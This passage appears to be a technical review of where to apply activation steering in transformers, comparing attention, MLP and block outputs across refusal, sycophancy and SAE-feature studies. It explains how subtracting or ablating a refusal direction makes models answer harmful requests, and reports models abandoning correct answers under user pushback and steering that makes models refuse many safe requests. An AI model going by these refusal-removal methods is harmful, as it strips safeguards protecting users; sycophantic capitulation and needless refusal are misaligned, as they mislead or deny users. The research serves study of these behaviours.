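The attention output and the block output are not interchangeable, because the MLP comes between them. Adding v to the attention output changes the block output by

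v + [MLP(x_mid + v) − MLP(x_mid)]

The first term reaches the block output directly through the stream, and the second is the MLP's response.

If a fixed vector seems to work better at the MLP output than at the block output of the same layer, the two experiments must have used different directions or lengths. If the layers also differ, the layer is another possible cause. Shah and colleagues, for example, got a better safety score by steering at the attention output than by steering on the stream. They would have got the same score by adding the same vectors to the stream just after attention, so the result doesn't show that the stream is a worse place to write.

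The equalities fail in Gemma 2 and 3 if the developer adds v before the output normalisation. Suppose the raw MLP output is (0, 2) and the gain is 1, so the layer adds (0, 1.41) to the stream. With v = (1, 0), the layer adds (0.63, 1.26) instead, and with v = (10, 0), it adds (1.39, 0.28). Making v ten times longer only about doubles the change along the first axis, which can never exceed 1.41, and removes most of what the MLP wrote along the second. As the developer increases the strength of v at this point, its contribution will therefore level off, while the damage to the MLP's own output will grow.

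Converting a vector from before the normalisation to after it involves multiplying by the gain. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* gives the gain in Gemma 2 as 1 + γ, where γ is the parameter stored in the model's files, so multiplying by γ alone gives the wrong direction.

### Ablation, clamping and scaling

Ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction, so the size of the change depends on the site. Suppose the residual stream enters a block with a value of 6 along a refusal direction, attention adds 0.5 and the MLP adds 1.5. The value at the block's output is then 8. The table gives this output value after each of four operations, assuming that changing the attention output doesn't change the MLP's output.

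| Operation along the direction | At the attention output | At the MLP output | At the block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ablate | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Clamp to 4 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Double | 8.5 | 9.5 | 16 |

Ablating at the MLP output deletes only the 1.5 that this MLP wrote, while ablating at the block output deletes the accumulated total. Clamping to the same value can raise or lower the feature at the block output, depending on where the clamp is applied. A developer who clamps a refusal feature to 4 to reduce refusals would reduce them by clamping at the block output but increase them by clamping at either sublayer output.

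Deleting the total isn't necessarily the cleaner intervention, because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this for pairs of matched prompts. If an activation is p on one prompt and q on its partner, and M is the midpoint between them, then setting the activation to c is a dose of

λ = 2(c − M) / (p − q)

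A dose of 1 leaves the prompt's value unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with its partner's value. They applied the formula to single neurons and similar units, but it works for any direction. Suppose the harmful prompt in the example has a harmless partner with a value of 5 at the block output, of which the MLP wrote −0.5. Ablation at the block output then has a dose of 2(0 − 6.5) / 3, or about −4.3, which is far past the harmless partner's −1. At the MLP output the dose is 2(0 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5, which is within the normal range of −1 to 1.

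Replacing a value with its dataset average gives a smaller dose on average, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. In both cases the dose depends on the data, so two sites can differ only because one received a larger dose. Choosing λ and calculating c from it removes this source of difference.

Ablating a direction at only one layer doesn't prevent later layers from writing along it again, so many refusal interventions ablate it at every layer. In a pre-norm model, removing the direction from the embedding and from every attention and MLP output is exactly equivalent to removing it from the residual stream after every addition, because a sum has no component along a direction if none of its terms do.

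When an intervention changes a whole head, it matters less whether the change comes before or after the output matrix. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sets a head's output to zero before the matrix, which removes exactly that head's contribution to the attention output. Replacing the head's output with its average also has the same effect before or after the matrix. But ablating a single direction at one head leaves whatever the other heads write along that direction.

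### The case for steering at the block output

An intervention can also be a trained function of the activation, often called an adapter. The equalities for fixed vectors no longer hold in this case, because the function has different inputs at different sites. For example, two tokens may have the same block output, (1, 3), but different MLP outputs, (0, 2) and (1, 1). An adapter at the block output has to change both tokens in the same way, while one at the MLP output can change them differently. If two tokens share an MLP output but not a block output, only an adapter at the block output can change them differently.

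Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, argue that the block output is the best site if the aim is to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. They start from the gated MLP:

m = W_d n, with n = φ(g) ⊙ p, g = W_g h and p = W_u h

Here h is the MLP's input, n holds the neuron activations, and φ is the nonlinear function. If an intervention changes the input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

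W_d [(φ′(g) ⊙ p) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If fine-tuning instead changes the three weight matrices by small amounts, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d) n + W_d [(φ′(g) ⊙ p) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The two bracketed parts have the same form, so a suitable Δh can imitate changes to W_g and W_u. The term (ΔW_d) n has no counterpart in the first formula. For example, if an MLP has one neuron with activation 2 and output vector (0, 1), it writes (0, 2). Changing the MLP's input can change only the activation, so the output stays on the second axis. Fine-tuning can change the output vector to (0.5, 1), which makes the neuron write (1, 2).

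Real MLPs have several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can usually be combined to reach any direction in the stream. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper, 2025) points out that this is difficult in practice because the match has to hold for every token. Adding a vector after the MLP avoids the problem because the vector doesn't have to pass through the neurons.

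However, the derivation compares only MLP outputs. The residual stream also carries a vector added at the attention output past the MLP, so the block output changes by Δh plus the MLP's response. To first order, a Δh chosen freely for each token could produce any change in the block output, unless the MLP's response exactly cancels Δh in some direction. The argument therefore shows that imitating fine-tuning with a simple adapter before the MLP will be difficult, but not that it is impossible to imitate fine-tuning from that site.

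The second step of the argument compares the MLP output with the block output. In a Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a two-choice test of commonsense reasoning, the MLP output's norm was 40 to 70% of the block output's, depending on the layer. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering at the MLP output covers at most 70% of the change that fine-tuning makes. This doesn't follow, because the norms describe what the two sites normally contain, while a vector added at the MLP output can change the block output by any amount in any direction. The norms are better evidence about what an adapter can take as input, since an adapter at the MLP output has no access to the rest of the residual stream.

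Their clearest example of this is an MLP with W_d = 0. Its output is always zero, so an adapter that reads only this output can add only a constant vector, while one at the block output can still respond to the input. An adapter at the block output can also exactly copy any linear adapter at the MLP output if the MLP outputs and the rest of the stream occupy separate subspaces. They normally overlap, though, and then the copy may be only approximate.

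The experiments used small adapters, trained at the block output of every layer and tested on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. ReFT is an earlier method that trains adapters on activations, and LoRA trains small additions to the weights.

| Model | Block-output adapters | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
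| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −6.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −10.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.9 | −4.7 | +0.8 |

The block-output adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. Adila and colleagues caution that their method both chooses a site and intervenes at every layer, and that the results don't fully separate the effects of the two. They also applied ReFT at every layer, but the two adapters differ in form as well, and it is unclear whether they differ in site. Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as acting on the MLP output, while the later paper also credits it with choosing the residual stream.

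An instruction-following test provides little evidence that the adapter's site matters. With equal rank and adapters at every layer, the linear block-output adapter won 11.00% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and ReFT won 10.96%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. With a smaller rank and adapters at only four layers, ReFT won 9.50%.

Adila and colleagues also trained one fixed vector per layer and compared these vectors with LoFIT, which trains interventions on attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed vectors scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning and LoFIT scored 9.2 points below. Most of the difference between them comes from Winogrande, where LoFIT scored 48.7%, no better than guessing, and the fixed vectors scored 86.6%. On the other five benchmarks, the fixed vectors led by an average of 1.5 points. One failed training run doesn't show that heads are a bad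 place to intervene, and in Qwen3 4B LoFIT scored higher than the fixed vectors.

The block output is still a sensible default for a trained adapter, because it gives the adapter access to everything in the stream. A fixed vector doesn't get this advantage. None of these benchmarks measured refusal, deception or any other safety behaviour.

### An unexplained difference between Llama and Gemma

In the same project, the group tested steering before the MLP. They moved one layer's attention output in a base model toward its value in a version of the model fine-tuned on Winogrande. They then measured how much closer the base model's predictions came to the fine-tuned model's over the first five generated tokens. In Llama this worked at many layers, especially the middle ones. In Gemma it had almost no effect after layer 0, but steering at the MLP output did work, particularly in the middle layers.

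The group concluded that something inside Gemma's MLP other than the nonlinear function φ blocks the signal. They had suspected φ, which is GELU in Gemma and SiLU in Llama, but the two terms through which it affects the steering formula, φ′(g) ⊙ p and φ(g), had similar sizes in the two models.

There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the vector also reaches later layers directly through the residual stream, so its effect would disappear only if the MLP wrote roughly the opposite of the vector, or if the vector mattered little to later layers in the first place. Second, the comparison used different vectors at the two sites. Only the MLP vector includes the effects of fine-tuning the MLP's own weights. If fine-tuning changed Gemma's attention outputs very little, steering with that small difference would also do very little.

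Output normalisation is another possible explanation, but nobody has tested it, and it can't be the whole explanation. Gemma normalises sublayer outputs and Llama doesn't, so if the experimenters changed the attention output before its normalisation, a large steering strength would have less effect in Gemma, as in the example with v = (10, 0). But Gemma normalises the MLP output in the same way, and steering worked there. Also, at a strength of exactly 1, the steered attention output is identical to the fine-tuned one, so if the gains match, normalising it gives exactly what the fine-tuned model would have added.

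The normalisation of the MLP's input could also contribute, though again only if the sites differ in some other way. It divides the change by the size of the whole stream, so the same change affects the MLP less when the stream is large, but the next layer's normalisation does the same to a change at the MLP output.

The simplest test would add the same vector at both sites in both models, at the same length and after any output normalisation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* also describes Gemma 3 variants without the output normalisations. Repeating the test on such variants would show how much the normalisations contribute, although the ones described have only 270 million parameters and little training.

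### How refusal steering acts through attention

A vector added to the residual stream in the middle of a model affects every later attention and MLP layer. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced these effects for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and applied it to every token at one layer. Subtracting the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

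Cheng and colleagues then removed one part of the steering vector's influence at a time. To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model without steering before each new token, saved all the attention weights, and used them in the steered run. They did the same for the value vectors, the content that attention copies between positions. In two further tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to either the value calculation or the MLPs. This removed the vector's direct effect there but kept its indirect effect through earlier components.

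The table shows the proportion of 100 harmful requests on which steering overcame refusal. The last column shows the average loss over these requests and the harmless ones, across all three models.

| What the researchers removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | |
| Changes to attention weights | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 8.8% |
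| Changes to value vectors | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 64% |
| Direct effect on value vectors | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 45% |

Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy, and hardly at all by changing where they attend. The mathematics explains part of this. If s is the steering vector, γ the gain of the attention layer's input normalisation, and c_j the scale that the normalisation applies at position j, then head h at position i gains the extra output

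(Σ_j A_ij c_j) W_V (γ ⊙ s)

where W_V is the matrix that produces the head's value vectors. The weights A_ij sum to one. If c_j is about the same at every position, their pattern makes no difference to this direct effect. Each head simply writes a fixed transformation of s, which Cheng and colleagues call its steering value vector. This depends on having s at every token. If a developer steers only one token, the weights determine how much of s reaches the others, and freezing them might matter much more.

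Removing the direct effect on MLPs almost eliminated steering in Llama but left most of it in Gemma. This fits the finding that Gemma responds little to steering before the MLP, but the two results come from different experiments, and Cheng and colleagues didn't examine the MLPs closely.

Steering vectors obtained by different methods also seem to use much the same pathways. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors, one to predict suitable answers token by token and one to prefer those answers over unsuitable ones. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42), but their important connections between components overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector could carry most of the effect of another. In all three models, 8 to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the difference-of-means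 vector's effect. A low cosine between two steering directions is therefore weak evidence that they work differently. These results cover only refusal and one steering layer per model.

### Making lengths comparable

Two sites can't be compared fairly if the intervention is much stronger at one of them, and published strengths use incompatible units. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) contrasts two common methods. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, while Activation Addition leaves each vector at whatever length the data gives it. A strength of 2 therefore means different things in the two methods. (Ablating a direction avoids this problem, because the result depends only on where the vector points.)

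A common solution is to report the change as a fraction of the stream's typical size at that layer:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / (average ‖x‖)

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports this ratio alongside the raw strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength the same way, because the stream's norm also grows with model size.

When the site is a sublayer output, the size of a change should be divided by the norm of the stream that the output joins. Suppose the stream has a norm of 250 and the attention output has a norm of 25. A change of 10% of the site's own norm has length 25 in the stream but only 2.5 at the attention output, so the stream would look more effective simply because the change there was ten times larger. By the second equality above, adding a vector of length 25 to the attention output has exactly the same effect as adding it to the stream just after.

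A fraction of the stream's norm can still be a poor guide to how much steering a behaviour needs. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model along directions for fear and other emotions. At layers 22 to 24, the stream's average norm was 244 to 391, but the difference-of-means vectors had norms of only 33 to 59. A strength of one full stream norm would have been about seven times the size of any contrast in the data, and would have produced degenerate text. The gap between the two class averages is often a more meaningful unit, since adding one gap moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. But the gap also differs between sites. In the refusal example above, it is 3 at the block output and 2 at the MLP output, so adding one gap at the MLP output moves the stream only two thirds as far. A fair comparison should therefore also report the absolute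 length.

Some methods set the length of the added vector separately for each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by a fraction of the token's residual stream norm, so that the same setting produces the same relative change at every layer and in every model. Because the added vector then depends on the input, adding it at the MLP output is no longer equivalent to adding it at the block output unless both use the same norm. This scaling also adds a very large vector to any token with a massive activation, often the first token, so a developer may want to exclude that token.

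Two directions of equal length can still need very different strengths. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) calibrated each sparse-autoencoder feature by raising its strength until answers to unrelated questions scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Using one strength for every feature had turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others. The safest way to compare sites is to sweep the strength at each one and compare behaviour at strengths that damage ordinary answers equally.

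### How later layers respond

Later layers often counteract a change made earlier in the model, and they can make up for a component that an experimenter removes. Ablating a component can therefore make it look less important than it is.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found such opposition in normal operation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's total output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with a cosine typically between −0.15 and −0.3. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and came mostly from the MLPs. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

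To check that a layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output before the later layer read it. The later layer's opposition changed almost linearly with the scaling, strengthening when they doubled the output and weakening when they reduced it. When they removed the output, the later layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output and partly replaced it.

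A layer opposes only some of the directions the previous layer writes in, and it amplifies others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear function and examined the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. Where layers opposed each other, the next layer's responses clustered near −1 and 0.5. A push of 5 along a direction with a response of −1 is gone one layer later, while the same push along a direction with a response of 0.5 grows to 7.5. Two steering vectors of equal length at the same site can therefore have very different effects. Patrawala and colleagues suggest choosing directions that the next layer doesn't oppose, but they haven't tested this.

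They also suggest that this opposition may explain why effective steering sometimes needs up to ten times a feature's highest normal strength. A linear response alone wouldn't make steering fail, because if the next layer cancels 40% of any push, doubling the strength still doubles what remains. Beyond twice the normal output, the opposition starts to weaken, so a very strong push may lose proportionally less, though by then the activations are far from normal.

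Ahmad and colleagues studied what happens after an ablation. They asked Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models whether simple factual statements were true, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then changed these core neurons by known doses and measured how the contributions of later units changed. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

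E(λ) = b + kλ

Here b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and k is the coupling to them. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. In 52 of them k was negative, meaning the unit opposed the core neurons' signal. These units look like backups when an experimenter deletes the core. For example, a unit with b = 0.5 and k = −2 contributes −1.5 in normal operation and 0.5 at a dose of zero. Its contribution rises by 2 because the signal it was opposing has gone, not because it has switched on to repair the damage. If the core neurons contributed 10, removing their signal would lower the total by only 8.

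The straight lines also predicted responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation. Earlier work had attributed part of this compensation to normalisation, because removing a component shrinks the stream and rescaling then enlarges everything else. In these tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The proportion of opposing units probably won't carry over to other tasks, because the researchers selected units connected with words for truth and falsehood and measured only a single-token answer. But two quite different experiments have now found responses that grow in proportion to the change. It is therefore useful to measure an intervention at several doses, since a single deletion can't distinguish units that always oppose a component from backup units that switch on when it is removed.

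A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie and colleagues steered five models with features unrelated to the question while the models explained how to do everyday tasks. Llama-3.3-70B, steered toward body positions, began its answer to a question about probability by discussing standing and sitting. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

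Much of this recovery seems to come from the text already in the context. An unsteered Llama-3.3-70B given an off-topic beginning corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. But on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a correction, so something else also helped the steered model stay on topic. A system prompt asking the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a prompt can weaken an intervention without any change to the intervention itself. A test that scores only the first few tokens would miss this effect.

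## How reliably interventions at each site change safety behaviour

A steering vector can change activations exactly as intended and still leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged, or improve it on some prompts and worsen it on others. An intervention is reliable if it passes four tests:

- Behaviour changes in the intended direction, by more than sampling error.
- The change grows steadily with steering strength over a usable range.
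- Other behaviour, including the quality of ordinary answers, stays about the same.
- The effect persists on data that the developer didn't use to build or tune the intervention.

The results also need two baselines. A random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and an instruction in the prompt shows whether steering is worth the extra effort. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) sets a good example by fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before testing and using random vectors of equal length as controls.

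The effect of steering cannot keep growing with strength. In a pre-norm model, every later sublayer receives a rescaled input, so its output stays bounded however large the added vector αv is. As the strength α grows, αv dominates the residual stream, and the final normalisation produces nearly the same vector for every prompt. The model then predicts the same tokens whatever the user asked. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this limit. In practice, the important measure is how wide a range of strengths works before the text breaks down.

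### Steering against sycophancy at three sites

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of sites for a safety behaviour. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A simulated user then objected ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and GPT-4o graded the answers before and after the objection. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

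Linear probes were first trained to distinguish dialogues where the model gave in from dialogues where it didn't. In Gemma, accuracy peaked at 99.6% on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs, while only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored highly. These figures may overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy. In the published example, the sycophantic answer opens with an apology, so a probe that reads the answer's tokens could succeed by recognising apologies.

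Genadi and colleagues then used the probes' weight vectors as steering directions. The table gives percentages.

| Intervention | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Gemma, second answers correct | Llama, sycophancy rate | Llama, second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
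| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, head steering in Gemma reduced abandoned answers from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a drop of 6 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 7. In Llama, it reduced them from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, far more than sampling error would explain.

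Steering Llama's heads along a random direction also cut the sycophancy rate, by 9 points, so about a third of the improvement may have little to do with sycophancy. The system prompt cut the rate by 14 points and left almost as many second answers correct as head steering did. In Gemma, the prompt didn't change the sycophancy rate, but it raised the accuracy of first answers from 52.4% to 62.8%.

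Head steering doesn't seem to have lowered the sycophancy rate by making the models refuse to change any answer. After the user objected, Llama corrected about 20 wrong answers without steering and about 18 with it. In Gemma the number rose from about 19 to 29.

The results on new data are weaker. Genadi and colleagues applied the best head settings to two other question sets, MMLU and ARC, and measured the sycophancy rate again:

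| Intervention | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| System prompt | 52.1 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction, heads | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Probe direction, heads | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

Head steering beat the random direction in all four cases, but Llama's drop of 27 points shrank to 5 on MMLU and 7 on ARC. Even a different split of TruthfulQA, with another model as the judge, gave a smaller effect in Llama. Head steering there raised the accuracy of second answers by 3.6 points, compared with 12.1 in the main experiment. (The table for this test labels the figures as sycophancy rates, but the text treats higher as better, so they are probably accuracies.)

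An existing truthfulness intervention is not a substitute. Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction improved both answers but barely changed how often the model gave in. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of -0.22 across attention heads.

### Are heads the better site?

Genadi and colleagues conclude that attention heads are a better place to steer against sycophancy than the other two sites, partly because the effect of steering varied more consistently with its strength there. But the experiment treated the sites differently in ways that could have produced the same result.

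The researchers didn't match the number of places they steered across heads, the stream and MLPs. They searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads, which could be in many layers, but steered the stream and MLPs at single layers. They did try steering several MLP layers in Llama, where second-answer accuracy fell from 41.5% with one layer to 36.0% with four. But they kept the strength at -10 for each layer, so the total strength was about four times higher with four layers. A lower strength at each of the four layers might have worked. The single-layer result of 41.5% is also higher than the 39.8% in the main comparison, which apparently didn't use the best MLP setting.

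The length of the added vector probably differed between sites too. The formula adds α · σ · w/‖w‖ to the activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, but Genadi and colleagues don't define σ. In the similar formula of *IDEEA* (2026), σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. If Genadi and colleagues also used each site's own standard deviation, the same α gives a different length at each site. Steering several MLP layers often produced nonsense such as "Most likely, but lemmas and leavers", which suggests that the vector was too long at least as much as it suggests that the site was bad. They also report no random-direction result for the residual stream, so readers can't tell how much of the effect there came from disturbing the activations in general.

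The directions came from probes at every site, but probe weights can be poor steering directions, so the comparison may not be fair. Suppose the class means differ by 4 along one axis, where the standard deviation is 4, and by 0.4 along another, where it is 0.1. If the two axes vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each axis by its gap divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 40. The probe therefore points almost entirely along the second axis, although the behaviours differ ten times as much along the first. The residual stream has many more coordinates than a single head output, so a probe there is more likely to pick up small but consistent differences.

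*AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), supports this explanation. Steering Gemma 2's residual stream with probe directions scored less than half as well as steering with difference-of-means directions.

Probe directions from selected heads worked better than a probe direction from one layer of the residual stream, but this doesn't show that the stream is a worse place to write. In Llama, mapping the head vectors through W_O and adding them to the stream just after attention would have had exactly the same effect as adding them at the heads. A proper test of the two sites would compare those mapped vectors with difference-of-means directions from the stream, at the same layers and with equal damage to ordinary answers.

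Genadi and colleagues also suggest that steering might work by reducing attention to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection, where the 32 heads with the best probes mostly attend. But a vector added to a head's output can't change that head's own attention weights, which have already been computed. It could only affect attention in later layers, and when Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights, refusal steering lost less than a tenth of its effect.

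### Choosing heads by their effect on long answers

Probe accuracy is only one way to choose heads. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose them by their causal effect on whole answers:

1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ at one point, such as a user who loves a haiku and one who hates it, and record the model's answer to each.
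2. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace one head's output with its value on the second.
3. Measure how far this favours the second prompt's answer, as log p(second answer) − log p(first answer).
4. Repeat for every head and steer the highest-scoring ones.

Replacing one head at a time takes many runs of the model. A gradient approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, and the heads selected with it worked equally well.

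The researchers tested the method on Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, using three tasks. The first was to make the model as critical of a haiku the user loves as of one the user hates. The second was to make it refuse harmless requests, which measures control over refusal without making the model safer. The third was to make it answer in verse. Another model judged the answers, and steering succeeded only if an answer got full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency, so damage to the text counted as failure.

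The table gives the success rate averaged over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads. The first three rows average over the three models with difference-of-means steering. The last row also averages over two other steering methods.

| Task | Heads chosen by causal effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
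| Verse | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All tasks and methods | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The advantage isn't uniform. In OLMo, probe-picked heads did slightly better on refusal (0.58 against 0.55). They also did better at reducing SOLAR's sycophancy (0.61 against 0.46) when the researchers replaced each head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts. The probes may have had too little data. With 100 answers split four to one, only 20 are left for validation, so accuracy moves in steps of five percentage points and many heads tie.

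These averages include many steering strengths that nobody would use, and the results at the best settings are different. For refusal in Qwen, steering every head at strength 1 succeeded on 94% of prompts, and steering a random 10% of heads at strength 8 did just as well. The choice of heads mattered when the researchers steered few of them. With 5% of heads, the best success rate was 90% for heads chosen by causal effect, 68% for random heads and 56% for heads chosen with probes.

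Selecting heads by causal effect may also make success less sensitive to the exact strength of the intervention. With 5% of heads selected this way, success stayed at 80% or more at strengths from 5 to 9. With all heads, doubling the strength from 1 to 2 cut success from 94% to 6%.

All these rates come from the same 50 prompts used to rank the heads and build the steering vectors. On new data, the best configurations succeeded on roughly 40 to 80% of prompts for refusal and only 10 to 30% for sycophancy. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of Qwen's heads had reached 100%. The new sycophancy test measured whether the model would go along with the opinions of supposed experts, so the vector may have captured harsh reviews of haiku more than resistance to flattery. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not steer MLPs or the residual stream, so their margins help with choosing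 among heads but don't show whether steering heads works better than steering the other sites.

### Steering refusal with one sparse feature

The Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite has dictionaries at all three sites, but its refusal experiment steers only the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues steered at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of Qwen3-4B. They found candidate features by running one refused hacking request through the dictionary, then chose the feature that steered best. They added its decoder direction at every token except the first. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

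| Model and test set | Harmful, normal | Harmful, steered | Safe, normal | Safe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 59.5 | 76.0 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3 | 40.1 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 41.7 | 66.7 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 68.5 | 95.0 | 3.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 40.5 | 54.9 | 4.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76.0 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 28.5 |

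Steering with the feature clearly increases refusal. He, Wang and colleagues wanted the model to refuse whether or not a request was harmful. As a safety measure, however, it would block too many safe requests. In the 4B model, refusals of safe requests rose by more points than refusals of harmful ones on every test set. On XSTest, which has 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts, steering added about 53 correct refusals and 121 unnecessary ones.

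In the 4B model, the random-feature control cut refusals of harmful XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%. A mild random push should not have such an effect, so the strength was probably high enough to damage the text. The scores can't confirm or rule this out, because they are based only on matching phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Incoherent text is counted as refusal if it contains one of those phrases and as compliance otherwise.

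Refusals of harmful requests peaked at steering strengths of 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at higher strengths. He, Wang and colleagues chose their strengths using the same three test sets on which they report scores, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. They used a difference-of-means refusal direction to choose the layer, but they report no scores for steering with that direction or for prompting the model to refuse, so it is unknown whether the sparse feature improved on either.

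### Sparse features against simpler steering

AxBench does make that comparison, though not for safety behaviours. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and steered the residual stream at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

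score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 on the three measures gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the intervention strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Steering score | AUROC for detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Trained rank-1 intervention (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
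| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

In AxBench, prompting performed best by a wide margin. Difference-of-means steering beat SAE features on 58.7% of comparisons, a modest lead between two weak methods. Longer steering vectors made every steering method worse at following instructions. But a prompt can easily request a mention of a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompts may hold up less well when the user is trying to override them, which AxBench doesn't test.

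Poor feature labels may explain part of the SAE result. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, AUROC rose to 0.917, but the steering score didn't improve. Choosing features by their effect on the output works better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), selecting features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the strongest competing method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports further gains from combining features with similar representations.

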